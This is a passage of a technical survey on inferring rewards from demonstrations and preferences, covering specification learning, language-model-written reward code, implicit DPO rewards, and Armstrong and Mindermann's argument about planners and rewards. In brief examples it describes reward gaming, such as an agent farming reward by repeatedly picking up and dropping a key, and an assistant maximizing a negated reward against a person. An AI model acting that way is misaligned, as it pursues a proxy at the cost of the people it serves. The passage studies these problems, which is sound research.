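A *task specification* is a reward with only two values, success and failure, that depends on the whole path, so it can express rules about what happened earlier. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (2017), Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues considered a robot moving on a grid. The robot was already given the goal of reaching a yellow charging tile without touching red lava tiles. It had to learn from five demonstrations that after stepping in blue water, it must visit a brown drying tile before recharging. A small grammar generated 930 candidate rules, and the algorithm found the correct one in about 95 seconds.

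The score does not penalize length. It compares how often the demonstrations satisfy a rule with how often random actions would. If random actions satisfy a rule a tenth of the time, each successful demonstration multiplies the rule's score by ten. A narrower rule therefore scores higher, as long as the demonstrations still satisfy it. If any rule were allowed, the highest-scoring one would accept only the five demonstrated paths. The grammar prevents this by allowing only formulas that are too short to list those paths.

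*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) improves the model of the demonstrator for environments where actions can fail. The paper tests it on six demonstrations of a similar task, one of which failed because the agent kept slipping. The table gives the natural logarithm of how many times more probable the demonstrations are under each specification than under random actions.

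| Specification | Relative log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Recharge | 5 |
| Recharge and avoid lava | 4 |
| Recharge and don't do it while wet | 15 |
| All three conditions (the true task) | 27 |

The longest specification, the true task, fits best, by a factor of e¹², or about 160,000, over the next best. Suppose a length penalty again divides the prior by 6 for each symbol. Adding "and always not red", the rule about lava, takes four symbols and so divides the prior by 1,296, which would still leave the true task ahead by about 125 to 1. But if all six demonstrations contributed equally, a single one would favor the true task by only e², or about 7. The penalty would then outweigh the evidence, and the observer would drop the rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia largely set priors aside, but they consider good ones essential for avoiding overfitting and for learning from one or two demonstrations.

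A later algorithm does include a length penalty. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, represent a task as a finite automaton, a simple machine that changes state when the agent reaches a tile of a certain color and accepts or rejects the finished path. They look for the automaton that minimizes

size + θ × surprise,

where size is the length of the automaton's description, surprise is the negative logarithm of the demonstrations' probability, and θ sets the balance between them.

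The search starts with a guess at the goal and looks for a path that makes the demonstrations surprising. For example, if the guess is "recharge and avoid lava", a wet agent's detour to a brown tile is surprising because the agent could have gone straight to the charger. The algorithm labels the direct path a failure, looks for small automata that agree with this label, and repeats.

The method found a probable automaton in fewer than six attempts when given one unfinished demonstration and told that the task included recharging and avoiding lava. When given two complete demonstrations without being told this, it also learned the drying rule. In both cases, once the agent had reached a certain tile, the learned automaton accepted different paths from the true task. These differences hardly affected behavior on this map, and many of the alternative automata had exactly the same score.

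Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues point out that nobody can learn to avoid lava from demonstrations on a map that has no lava. A penalty on description length makes this worse, because any condition that never affects the demonstrations makes the description longer without improving the fit. The observer will therefore prefer the task without the lava rule.

### Are the goals people invent short?

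In *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) collected goals directly instead of inferring them from behavior. They asked people to invent single-player games in a simulation of a child's bedroom with balls, blocks and other objects. They translated the resulting 98 games by hand into a small programming language. Each program takes a record of what a player did and returns a score.

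The games reused some parts heavily. The researchers counted 126 different structures, ignoring which objects they involved, and the five most common made up 47.5% of all occurrences. Combining the three most common gives a simple game of throwing a ball into a bin. But 63 of the structures occurred only once. In one participant's game, players had to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A prior that favors short programs would make a game like this very improbable.

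Description length also doesn't reflect some distinctions that people find obvious. Participants threw balls and stacked blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls. "Stack the balls" is as short as "stack the blocks", so a length prior assigns them the same probability.

To generate new games, Davidson and colleagues trained a fitness function to score human-made games above randomly altered versions. Its 89 features included the size and depth of the program, but also redundancy, how well the parts of a game fit together, and whether its conditions were feasible according to records of people playing in the room. The model then searched for varied programs with high scores.

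One hundred people rated human-made and generated games. Their ratings did not differ significantly between human-made games and generated games with the same broad characteristics on any of seven measures, including fun and human-likeness. They rated generated games with new combinations of characteristics as less human-like and less fun to play. Some of these games combined sensible parts that did not belong together, such as throwing golf balls and placing blocks.

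The participants were inventing games, so their goals were probably more elaborate than fetching a glass of water. Still, the study is evidence against using length alone as a prior over human goals. A better prior would also need to account for which parts people often combine and what is physically sensible.

### Filling the gaps in a reward program

An engineer can supply much of this knowledge directly. In *Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (2021), Zhou and Li start with a *sketch*, a reward program that is complete except for its numbers. For a task in which an agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the sketch includes events such as picking up the key and unlocking the door. Demonstrations help determine how much each event is worth.

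The engineer also adds constraints, such as requiring that no event earn more than reaching the goal. Without a large enough penalty for dropping the key, for example, an agent could earn unlimited reward by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it. Every set of numbers that satisfies the constraints has the same prior probability, so this prior does not favor short programs.

On this task and a harder one with several rooms, one demonstration worked about as well as ten. Programs learned in small mazes also sped up training in larger ones. To test whether the sketch alone explained the benefit, Zhou and Li filled it with random numbers that satisfied the constraints. On the key-and-door task, agents still learned faster than with the original reward, which was given only for reaching the goal. On the task with several rooms, they learned more slowly, so the numbers mattered as well as the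 sketch.

The demonstrations did not have to reveal that keys and doors were important, because the engineer had already written those events into the program.

### Reward code written by language models

A language model can write a whole reward function as code. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes Eureka, which writes reward code from a task description and revises it using training statistics. Its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. But Eureka is given the intended goal in words, so it doesn't have to infer it from behavior.

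*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) drops the task description. A language model receives trajectories from an expert and from an agent acting at random, and writes Python programs meant to score the expert's states higher. The system keeps the programs that best separate the two groups and returns them to the model, along with their mistakes, for improvement.

They tested this on BabyAI, a set of small worlds with colored balls, keys and doors. With eight expert trajectories per task, the programs separated expert states from random ones perfectly on new data. The researchers then compared agents trained on the programs with agents trained on the true reward. The table shows success rates for some of the tasks. The researchers invented the two marked "new" so that the language model could not have seen them in public code.

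| Task | True reward | Inferred code |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% |
| Pick up an object at a given location | 21% | 26% |
| Place an object between others (new) | 9% | 9% |
| Open the matching door (new) | 79% | 35% |

The code usually did as well as the true reward, but the last row shows that a program can separate the examples perfectly and still do worse. The code for the matching door probably differed from the true reward, since an exact copy should have done about as well. The code may have rewarded the wrong thing, or given hints that misled the agent during training. A program only had to distinguish the expert's final states from a random agent's, and many properties could do that. In other experiments, Sapora and colleagues also used the trained agent's own trajectories as examples of what not to reward. They considered this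 unnecessary in BabyAI, but it might have exposed a wrong program here.

These results are not evidence that short code recovers the intended reward. The search had no penalty for length, so any preference for short programs came from the language model. The researchers sometimes asked for additional terms because a correct but simple reward had left the agent stuck partway through a task.

In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) use inferred code in a safer way. Their system uses five demonstrations to write a program that estimates a robot's progress, then uses the estimate as a potential for reward shaping. The robot still receives the true reward, which signals success or failure. A bad program can slow learning, but under the shaping guarantee it can't change which behavior is best. The method doesn't have to infer the intended reward, because someone has already supplied it.

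### How the vocabulary changes the answer

The drying rule shows how much a rule's length depends on the words available to describe it. Written in terms of the colors that the robot could detect, the rule is "always, if yellow and once blue, then not blue since brown", which has ten symbols (counting "if" and "then" as one). A competing rule, "always, if yellow, then once brown", has five symbols and says that the robot must visit a brown tile before every recharge, wet or not.

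Suppose the agent starts in water and can't return to it after leaving. The same paths then satisfy both rules, so demonstrations on this map can't distinguish between them. If each additional symbol makes a rule one-sixth as likely, the competing rule is 7,776 times as likely as the true one. Adding the word "dry" to the vocabulary shortens the true rule to "always, if yellow, then dry", which has four symbols. If we ignore the small effect of having one more word to choose from, the true rule is then six times as likely as its competitor.

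| Vocabulary | Symbols in the true rule | Symbols in the competing rule | Preferred rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colors only | 10 | 5 | Competing rule, 7,776 to 1 |
| Colors and "dry" | 4 | 5 | True rule, 6 to 1 |

The choice matters on a map where the robot starts dry, because a robot with the competing rule will make a pointless trip to a brown tile. The designer prevented this by adding "dry", but had to know in advance that being dry might matter.

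An observer who learns many tasks can build up a vocabulary. After the first task that requires "dry", the observer can store its definition and use the word to keep descriptions of later tasks short. Sapora and colleagues' system did something similar when it learned a single reward program for many BabyAI tasks. It wrote many new functions at first, but after about ten rounds it mostly reused existing ones, such as a function that finds the agent's position. Such a vocabulary helps when later tasks resemble earlier ones.

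No vocabulary can make up for missing inputs, such as the food's location, which Tien and colleagues hid. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that precise reward code can still be misaligned with the intended behavior if the variables it can read omit an important part of the task.

### Are human concepts good enough?

One could reply that the vocabulary need not be arbitrary, because the goals belong to people and the observer should therefore describe them in human concepts. Lange and Kording (2025) offer some support for this in *Causality in the human niche*. They argue that the world is remarkably simple when we describe it with the right variables. A physicist would explain a breaking vase in terms of kinetic energy, stress and countless molecules, but the everyday explanation is that the cat knocked it off the shelf. They also describe human goals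 as coarse-grained and built from parts, which is how a grammar represents them. People design much of their environment for other people, so human concepts tend to fit it.

The experiments partly support this. Three everyday connectives were enough to predict people's judgments closely, though the experiment involved only visits to a few places. In BabyAI, where the world consists of objects and colors, a language model trained on human writing needed only eight demonstrations per task. The approach worked less well on a simulated humanoid robot, whose state is a long list of numbers. Agents trained on the inferred code earned about 5,800 to 5,900 points, while those trained on the true reward earned about 6,500. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model has trouble reasoning about so many numbers.

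However, human concepts can express unintended goals as easily as intended ones. "Visit a drying tile before recharging" is a perfectly natural instruction, and so is "stack the balls". A human vocabulary rules out many strange rewards, but the observer still has to choose among the ordinary ones, and the shortest of these may be wrong. (All of these methods also assume that the observer knows how the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the length of the planner and the reward together.)

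Descriptions in human language are also short partly because people leave things out. Someone who asks for a block on the desk seldom adds "without breaking anything", because most listeners will assume it. An observer who measures simplicity by counting words will treat the goal as more complex when that condition is included. In Davidson and colleagues' collection, the game that stated the condition used two structures that appeared in no other game.

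## Rewards that copy the behavior of an agent assumed to be rational

As before, the observer knows how the agent plans. An agent's behavior can be explained by a short goal, or by a reward for repeating the actions in the demonstrations. Such a *behavior-copying reward* exists for every policy, and an observer learns nothing from it about what the agent wants. It can be described without listing what to do in every situation, so a preference for short descriptions may not exclude it, even though such a list is usually much longer than a goal.

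### Three ways to turn a policy into a reward

The crudest copying reward gives 1 for the observed action in each state and 0 for any other. If the interaction never ends, an agent that follows the observed policy collects 1 at every step and can't do better. Cao and colleagues mention such rewards as a pathological solution to IRL.

If episodes can end, this reward may not reproduce the behavior. In the four-square corridor with a terminal goal, the agent in square 3 gets 1 for finishing, but stepping back and forth between squares 3 and 2 forever is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.81) = 4.74, so it never finishes. Subtracting 1 from every reward fixes this. The observed action gets 0 and any other gets −1, so no route totals more than 0, and only the observed behavior totals exactly 0.

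The *optimal advantage function*, A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), is more informative. Here V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, and Q*(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. The best action has an advantage of 0, and every worse action has a negative advantage. The penalties for moving left in the corridor equal the advantages of those moves. For example, at square 3, V* is 1 and Q* for moving left is 0.81, so the advantage of moving left is −0.19.

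An agent that gets a bonus for randomness has a copying reward of its own, log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that it takes action a. To derive it, let ν(s) be the value of state s, including future bonuses. Such an agent chooses actions with probability

π(a|s) = exp(r(s, a) + γE[ν(s′)] − ν(s)).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives the formula of Cao and colleagues, which Shehab and colleagues used for rewards that change over time:

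r(s, a) = log π(a|s) − γE[ν(s′)] + ν(s).

Since ν can be any function of the state, we can set it to zero everywhere, which leaves only log π(a|s).

If the agent goes right in square 1 with probability 0.9, the copying reward is log 0.9 = −0.11 for going right and log 0.1 = −2.30 for going left. The randomness bonus for an action is −log π(a|s), which exactly cancels its reward. Every state is therefore worth zero, as we assumed, and the agent has no reason to look ahead. Cao and colleagues observe that many IRL methods implicitly assume such a myopic demonstrator.

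If ν is the value function for the intended reward, the formula makes log π equal to the intended reward plus a shaping term, γE[ν(s′)] − ν(s). Gleave and Toyer show that log π is the advantage function for this kind of agent, and that a new agent trained on an advantage function has that same function as its own advantage. Repeating the inference on an agent trained on log π therefore returns log π and reveals nothing new.

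### Short goals, long tables and short programs

On a grid of 100 squares with five actions, a policy table specifies one action per square, which takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits per square, or 232 bits in total. Specifying one of the 100 squares as the goal takes about 7 bits. If the prior probability halves with every extra bit, the goal starts out about 2²²⁵ times as likely as the policy table. A table of advantages takes about 4,000 bits if each of its 500 numbers takes 8 bits.

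However, a program can calculate the table. "Plan for this goal, then give 0 for the planned action and −1 for any other" is a complete description of a copying reward. The observer already uses a planner to predict what an agent with a given goal will do, so the program only has to call that planner. Suppose the extra instruction takes 20 bits.

| Description of the reward | Bits, 100 squares | Bits, 10,000 squares |
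|---|---|---|
| Goal | 7 | 14 |
| Plan for the goal, then reward the planned action | 27 | 34 |
| Table of the policy | 232 | 23,220 |

The goal's advantage over the table grows with the size of the grid, but its advantage over the program stays at 20 bits, which still makes the goal about a million times as likely as the program. That 20-bit advantage depends on the choice of language. It would be much larger in a language without a planner, and it could disappear in one whose basic instruction is "reward what a planner for this goal would do".

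The goal's advantage also depends on the goal being simple. If the demonstrator instead liked each of the 100 squares to one of eight degrees, that reward would take 300 bits to write out, but a table of the resulting behavior would still take only 232. More generally, on this grid, a length prior favors a copy of the behavior over any reward that takes much more than 232 bits to describe. It is therefore most likely to favor copying when the demonstrator's preferences are complicated.

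### What the copy loses when the environment changes

Suppose someone swaps the controls in the corridor, so that "right" moves the agent left. An agent rewarded for reaching square 4 now presses "left" and gets there. An agent trained on a copying reward keeps pressing "right", walks to square 1 and stays against the wall. If the copying reward is the advantage function, this agent earns a total of 0, the highest possible, so its rewards would not reveal the failure.

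The program that plans for a goal is a special case because what it rewards depends on which environment it plans with. If it uses the current environment, it rewards pressing "left" after the swap, and its agent does what the designer wanted. To reward the old behavior, it has to plan with the old environment, which may require storing a description of it. A 10 by 10 grid has 180 places for a wall between neighboring squares, so an irregular maze can take 180 bits to store, which would make the harmful program much longer than the harmless one. An open grid takes almost no space to describe, so a length prior offers little protection there.

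An algorithm can also learn a reward for copying the expert without anyone choosing that reward. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, without restrictions on the form of the reward, adversarial IRL converges to log π, the log-probability of each action under the expert's policy. In several of the paper's experiments, this reward only encouraged the agent to mimic the expert and failed once the environment changed.

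The paper's remedy is to write the learned function as g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) and keep only g as the reward. Because g depends only on the state, it can't reward a particular action, and h can absorb the shaping. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state, g equals the true reward up to a constant.

This result needs one more condition, which Gleave and Toyer illustrate with a checkerboard. If every move leads to a neighboring square, the agent alternates between white and black squares. With γ = 0.9, we can subtract 1 from the reward of every white square and add 0.9 to that of every black square without changing the agent's behavior, because the discounted changes add up to the same total along every path from a given square. Letting the agent stay where it is removes this ambiguity. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks,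 such as simulated robots and Atari games, meet the condition. The remedy also can't represent a demonstrator who cares about the actions themselves, for example because some take more effort.

### Language models as their own reward models

Developers who train a chatbot to get high scores from a reward model usually add a penalty that keeps it close to a reference model, such as the chatbot before this training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced a method, DPO, that skips the separate reward model. For a prompt x, the best policy gives an answer y the probability

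π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π_ref is the reference model, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

People compare answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels in every comparison. DPO drops this term and trains the language model until the *implicit reward*, β log(π/π_ref), predicts the preferences. This reward is log π measured relative to the reference model. Dropping the last term is the same step as setting ν to zero.

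For example, suppose the reference model gives each of two possible answers a probability of 0.5, and β = 1. If people prefer the first answer 80% of the time, DPO trains the model to give it with probability 0.8. The implicit rewards are log 1.6 = 0.47 and log 0.4 = −0.92. Rewards of 5 and 3.61 predict the same preferences and lead to the same model. The theory behind DPO shows that, under mild assumptions, every set of rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt includes one of this form. Choosing that form therefore does no harm if the only aim is to train the chatbot.

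The same is true when the answer is treated one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) prove that the implicit reward for each token is its true reward shaped by the optimal value function, which is the token's advantage. Each new token is always added to the end of the text, so no one can change the dynamics as in the corridor. The two answers being compared also start from the same prompt and then end, so the shaping cancels in every comparison.

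The shaping may even be useful. In one example, an accurate summary of a post about a job offer was changed to raise the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and turn the entry-level position into a management one. The implicit reward singled out the altered words, although people had only compared whole summaries.

The implicit reward causes problems when developers use it to judge unfamiliar answers. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with an explicit reward model, which calculates a score from the language model's internal representation of the answer. Both started from the same language models and were trained on the same preferences. The table shows how often each ranked two answers correctly after training on general chat, averaged over six language models.

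| Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| New examples of the same kind | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

In a more controlled test, the researchers trained both kinds of model to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time. This happens because training the implicit reward raises the probability of particular tokens, which can lower the probability of different tokens with the same meaning. A paraphrase is a little like the swapped controls, because different actions produce the same outcome that people care about.

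A competing explanation is that an implicit reward model must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. Razin and colleagues tested this on the task of finding a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models recognized correct routes 99.3% of the time but couldn't produce any, so this explanation fails. Razin and colleagues' own explanation doesn't account for why the implicit reward did better on mathematics and code, which they leave as an open question.

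Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) prove in *Explicit Preference Optimization* that DPO and related methods don't balance the preferences against the reference model as well as they could, and trace this to the substitution that creates the implicit reward. Their alternative trains the language model without that substitution.

### An advantage mistaken for a reward

Researchers can also learn a copying reward by misunderstanding what people's preferences mean. Most methods assume that a person comparing two short clips of behavior prefers the one that collects more reward. In the corridor, moving from square 2 to square 3 and moving from square 2 to square 1 both collect nothing, so under this assumption a person would be indifferent. But most people would prefer the step toward the goal, which fits a model based on *regret*, or how much worse the agent's choices were than the best ones. The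 regret is 0 for the step to square 3 and 0.171 for the step to square 1.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) ask what happens if people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes they judge by reward. The algorithm assigns each action a number so that the totals predict people's choices. Because regret is the negative of the total advantage, these numbers estimate the advantage function, but the algorithm passes them to a planner as if they were rewards.

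An exact advantage function, used as the reward in the original environment, has the same optimal policies as the true reward. Its highest value in every state is 0, so the best possible total is 0, and an agent achieves it by always taking an action with the highest advantage. It also speeds up learning, as shaping with the optimal values did in the four-room grid. In 100 small grids, agents trained by Q-learning needed less experience with the learned advantage than with the true reward.

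The optimal policies also stay the same whatever the discount, which is harmful if the discount should affect behavior. Under the designer's step cost in the charging-station example, a toll was worth paying at γ = 0.99 but not at γ = 0.9. A robot that uses the advantage function for γ = 0.9 as its reward will not pay the toll at either discount.

Estimation errors can be more serious. Adding a constant to every number doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length, so the data don't determine the constant. An agent that plans with these numbers may never finish if the constant is too high, as when every reward in the corridor rose by 0.2, and may end a task it should continue if the constant is too low. The constant makes no difference to an agent that takes the action with the highest number in each state.

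Knox and colleagues tested this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, using simulated preferences based on regret. They compared agents that planned with the learned function as a reward with agents that took the action it rated highest. They predicted that planning agents would never finish if some loop earned a positive total, and would finish if every loop earned a negative one. The two agents performed differently in only 75 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of them. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

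Knox and colleagues recommend letting clips continue after the episode has ended, with a reward of 0 for each further step, which ties the learned values to a fixed zero. In their tests, this brought the highest learned value in each state closer to 0, but not to 0. Subtracting the highest value in each state would make it exactly 0, but they advise against this because it could change which policies are optimal if people had judged the clips by reward.

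They also reinterpret how developers train chatbots. A conversation has many turns, but developers usually train the chatbot to maximize the score of its next reply alone, as if later turns didn't matter. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward. If it is an advantage, the same code is correct, because the score already includes the reply's effect on later turns. But a developer who wanted to reuse the score as a reward in longer tasks or with different dynamics would need a different algorithm to recover the reward behind the advantage.

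Another response is to learn a policy instead of a reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) replaces the advantage in the regret model with a multiple of log π and trains the policy directly on people's choices. In simulated robot tasks, the method matched others that use reinforcement learning, while training 1.6 times as fast and using a quarter of the parameters. The learned policy is always optimal for some reward, but the method doesn't identify that reward.

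Researchers were still working on both interpretations in 2026. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats a reward learned from regret-based preferences as approximately an advantage, and relies on the result that maximizing it gives an equivalent optimal policy. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds regret into a method similar to DPO, on the grounds that people compare an answer with better ones they can imagine.

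*SP3O* (2026) points out that the regret model requires evaluators to know or estimate the advantage, and proposes a compromise between judging by reward and judging by regret. Evaluators who misunderstand the environment may estimate the advantage badly. For example, if they wrongly believe a door is locked, they will mark down an agent that walks toward it. A method that treats their judgments as rewards will then teach the agent to avoid the door, even if the evaluators want what is behind it.

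## Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity cannot reveal preferences

An observer can use an agent's behavior to rule out every reward that would have led it to act differently, but only if the observer knows how the agent plans. People forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge probabilities, so an algorithm that learns from them has to work out both what they want and how they go wrong in pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can separate the two, and that Occam's razor, preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't solve the problem. As Skalse points out, their observer has to learn the reward and the behavioral model together, from a single stream of data.

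### Any reward fits some planner

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the reward function, and p is the planner, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills, habits and biases. A pair is *compatible* with the person's policy π when p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never come up, so further observation can't add anything. But many pairs of a planner and a reward function are still compatible with that policy. In a four-square corridor, for example, three different pairs all describe an agent that goes right in every square.

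| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| To reach square 4 | Competently |
| To stay out of square 4 | It always picks the worst action for its purpose |
| Nothing | It goes right out of habit |

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem states that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always returns the policy. Observing an agent in environments with different dynamics can narrow down its reward if we know how it plans, but it can't remove this ambiguity, because a planner can ignore the reward in every environment.

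### The cost of not knowing

Suppose an assistant has to act for someone without knowing that person's reward function. The regret of the assistant's policy π under a reward R is

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R),

where V*(R) is the best achievable return and V(π, R) is the return that π earns. For any policy the assistant might follow, there is a reward under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward.

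To see why, let R be the reward with the widest gap between the returns of the best and worst policies, M and m. A policy that earns v under R has a regret of M − v. Under −R, the best possible return is −m and the policy earns −v, so its regret is v − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. For example, if returns under R range from −10 to 10, a policy that earns 4 under R has a regret of 6 under R and 14 under −R.

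The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents whose reward signal may be wrong. In one example, a household robot observes full reward whenever it stands in the shower. Either this reward or the reward for baking cakes may be faulty, and the robot can't tell which. A conference reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* objected that the bound was therefore not new, and advised more emphasis on the results about simplicity.

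The bound covers the worst case over all reward functions, however bizarre. It doesn't apply to an observer who has good reason to think some planners and rewards are more likely than others. Simplicity would be a natural basis for that judgment, so it matters whether a length prior would help.

### Three degenerate pairs

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three compatible pairs that reveal nothing about what the person wants.

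| Planner | Reward | What an assistant would do to maximize this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | Act as the person would, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action that π takes, 0 for any other | Anything except what the person would do |

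The greedy planner's reward is a copying reward, like the ones that fit an agent known to be rational.

All three pairs are nearly as short as any compatible pair can be. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and let (p, R) be the shortest compatible pair. We can turn its program into a program for the policy by adding one instruction, "apply p to R". If that instruction takes a bits,

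K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a.

We can then turn the program for π into the indifferent pair by adding a reward of zero and the instruction "ignore the reward and return this policy". If these additions take b bits, the indifferent pair is at most a + b bits longer than the shortest pair. For the greedy pair, we instead add a reward that gives 1 if the action matches this policy and 0 otherwise, and a loop that finds the action with the highest reward. For the anti-greedy pair, we also add two minus signs.

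Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if none of these additions takes more than c bits, for some c that we consider small. A rigged language could make the intended pair the shortest by encoding it as a single 0, and they acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable language. (The vocabulary of a goal grammar raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale.)

Even a small constant c can have a large effect on the pairs' relative probabilities. Suppose the shortest pair for some person takes 10 million bits and c is 60. Each degenerate pair then takes at most 10,000,060 bits. If the prior probability halves with every extra bit, the shortest pair is about 10¹⁸ times as likely as one that is 60 bits longer. So the proof doesn't show that a length prior would choose a degenerate pair. The same reviewer asked for an upper limit on the constant in the draft, because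 the number of pairs within c bits of the shortest grows exponentially with c.

### The opposite reward

The pair (−p, −R) has the opposite reward but also produces exactly the same behavior as the intended pair (p, R). Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner by (−p)(R) = p(−R), so applying −p to −R gives p(−(−R)), which is p(R). Negating both the planner and the reward converts either pair into the other, so their lengths differ by at most c bits.

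This is the most worrying result, because an assistant that maximizes −R will do as badly as possible by the person's own standards. In the corridor, it would block the way to square 4.

A small difference in length could still favor the intended pair if negations make a description longer, but this depends on the language. "Maximize the reward of 1 at square 4" and "minimize the reward of −1 at square 4" are equally long in a language that has both words. In a language that can only minimize, the second description is shorter. The choice of language is not evidence of which end of the corridor the agent wants to reach.

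### The conjecture that the reasonable pair is longer

The results so far don't show that the pair we want is longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about rationality, and they conjecture that a reasonable pair is not close to the shortest. They don't define "reasonable" formally, because a formal definition would probably solve the problem. They give three arguments for the conjecture.

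The first is that human irrationality is very complicated. In experiments on *anchoring*, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong this effect is, why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and which people are most susceptible. It has to do the same for every other bias in every situation. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, because the person never makes a mistake under the indifferent and greedy pairs, and every action is a mistake of the same size under the anti-greedy pair.

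They also argue that a reasonable pair contains information that isn't in the behavior, because people disagree about what is rational. In one study, American and Indian participants explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. People give different answers to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. The order of questions can also affect how people assess their own values. A reasonable pair would therefore reflect the judge's culture and history as well as the behavior of the person judged.

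Finally, they argue that nobody has found a simple way to infer preferences from behavior, although people have thought about rationality for thousands of years. Economists' theory of *revealed preference* is the most explicit attempt. It assumes that people choose what they want, which implies that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal wanted to fail.

### Charging for time, or for only one component

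A short program can take a long time to run. The greedy planner seems wasteful because it has to run π once for every available action to find the one with the highest copying reward. One might therefore hope to exclude degenerate pairs by adding the running time, or its logarithm, to the program's length.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann argue that accounting for running time doesn't help. The indifferent planner runs π only once, so it takes hardly any longer than the policy itself. For the greedy pair, they let the planner read the reward's source code. If the planner recognizes code of the form "run π and give 1 if the action matches", it can run π once and return that action. The proof is only a sketch, and the result for the greedy and anti-greedy pairs depends on letting planners read source code.

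Penalizing only the length of the reward favors the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere. Penalizing only the length of the planner favors the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally long would exclude all three, but not a mixture of them. For example, a planner could ignore the reward in half of all situations and greedily follow a copying reward in the other half. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that this may not be the simplest pair that meets the length requirement, but they see no reason to expect a reasonable pair to be simpler.

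An observer could also explicitly exclude the three pairs, which would take only a couple of bits. Armstrong has replied that slightly different degenerate pairs would take their place, and that excluding those too would amount to specifying the intended pair by hand.

### Could the intended pair be the shortest?

The shortest program that generates a person's behavior might be one that runs the intended planner on the intended reward. One reply to the paper points out that every proved result is consistent with this possibility. If so, the indifferent pair's program for π would contain the intended pair plus an instruction to apply the planner to the reward. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer than the intended pair, so a search for the shortest pair would find the intended one first.

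On this view, none of the three arguments supports the conjecture. Human biases are complicated, but so is human behavior, and only the difference in length matters. The pair contains more information than the policy, but so does every program that generates the policy, including the shortest. A long, unfinished search does not support the conjecture either, since people have also searched for the laws of physics for centuries without finishing.

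The reply uses physics to suggest that the original argument proves too much. Physicists explain the history of the universe with laws and initial conditions, much as the observer explains behavior with a planner and a reward. An empty universe with the law "this exact history happens" fits every observation. So does a universe whose initial conditions contain the whole history and whose laws do nothing. Both explanations are at most a constant longer than the shortest one, yet few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to physics. Choosing a bad explanation would matter in physics too, because physicists use laws to work out what would happen under different initial conditions, and the law "this exact history happens" gives the same history for all of them.

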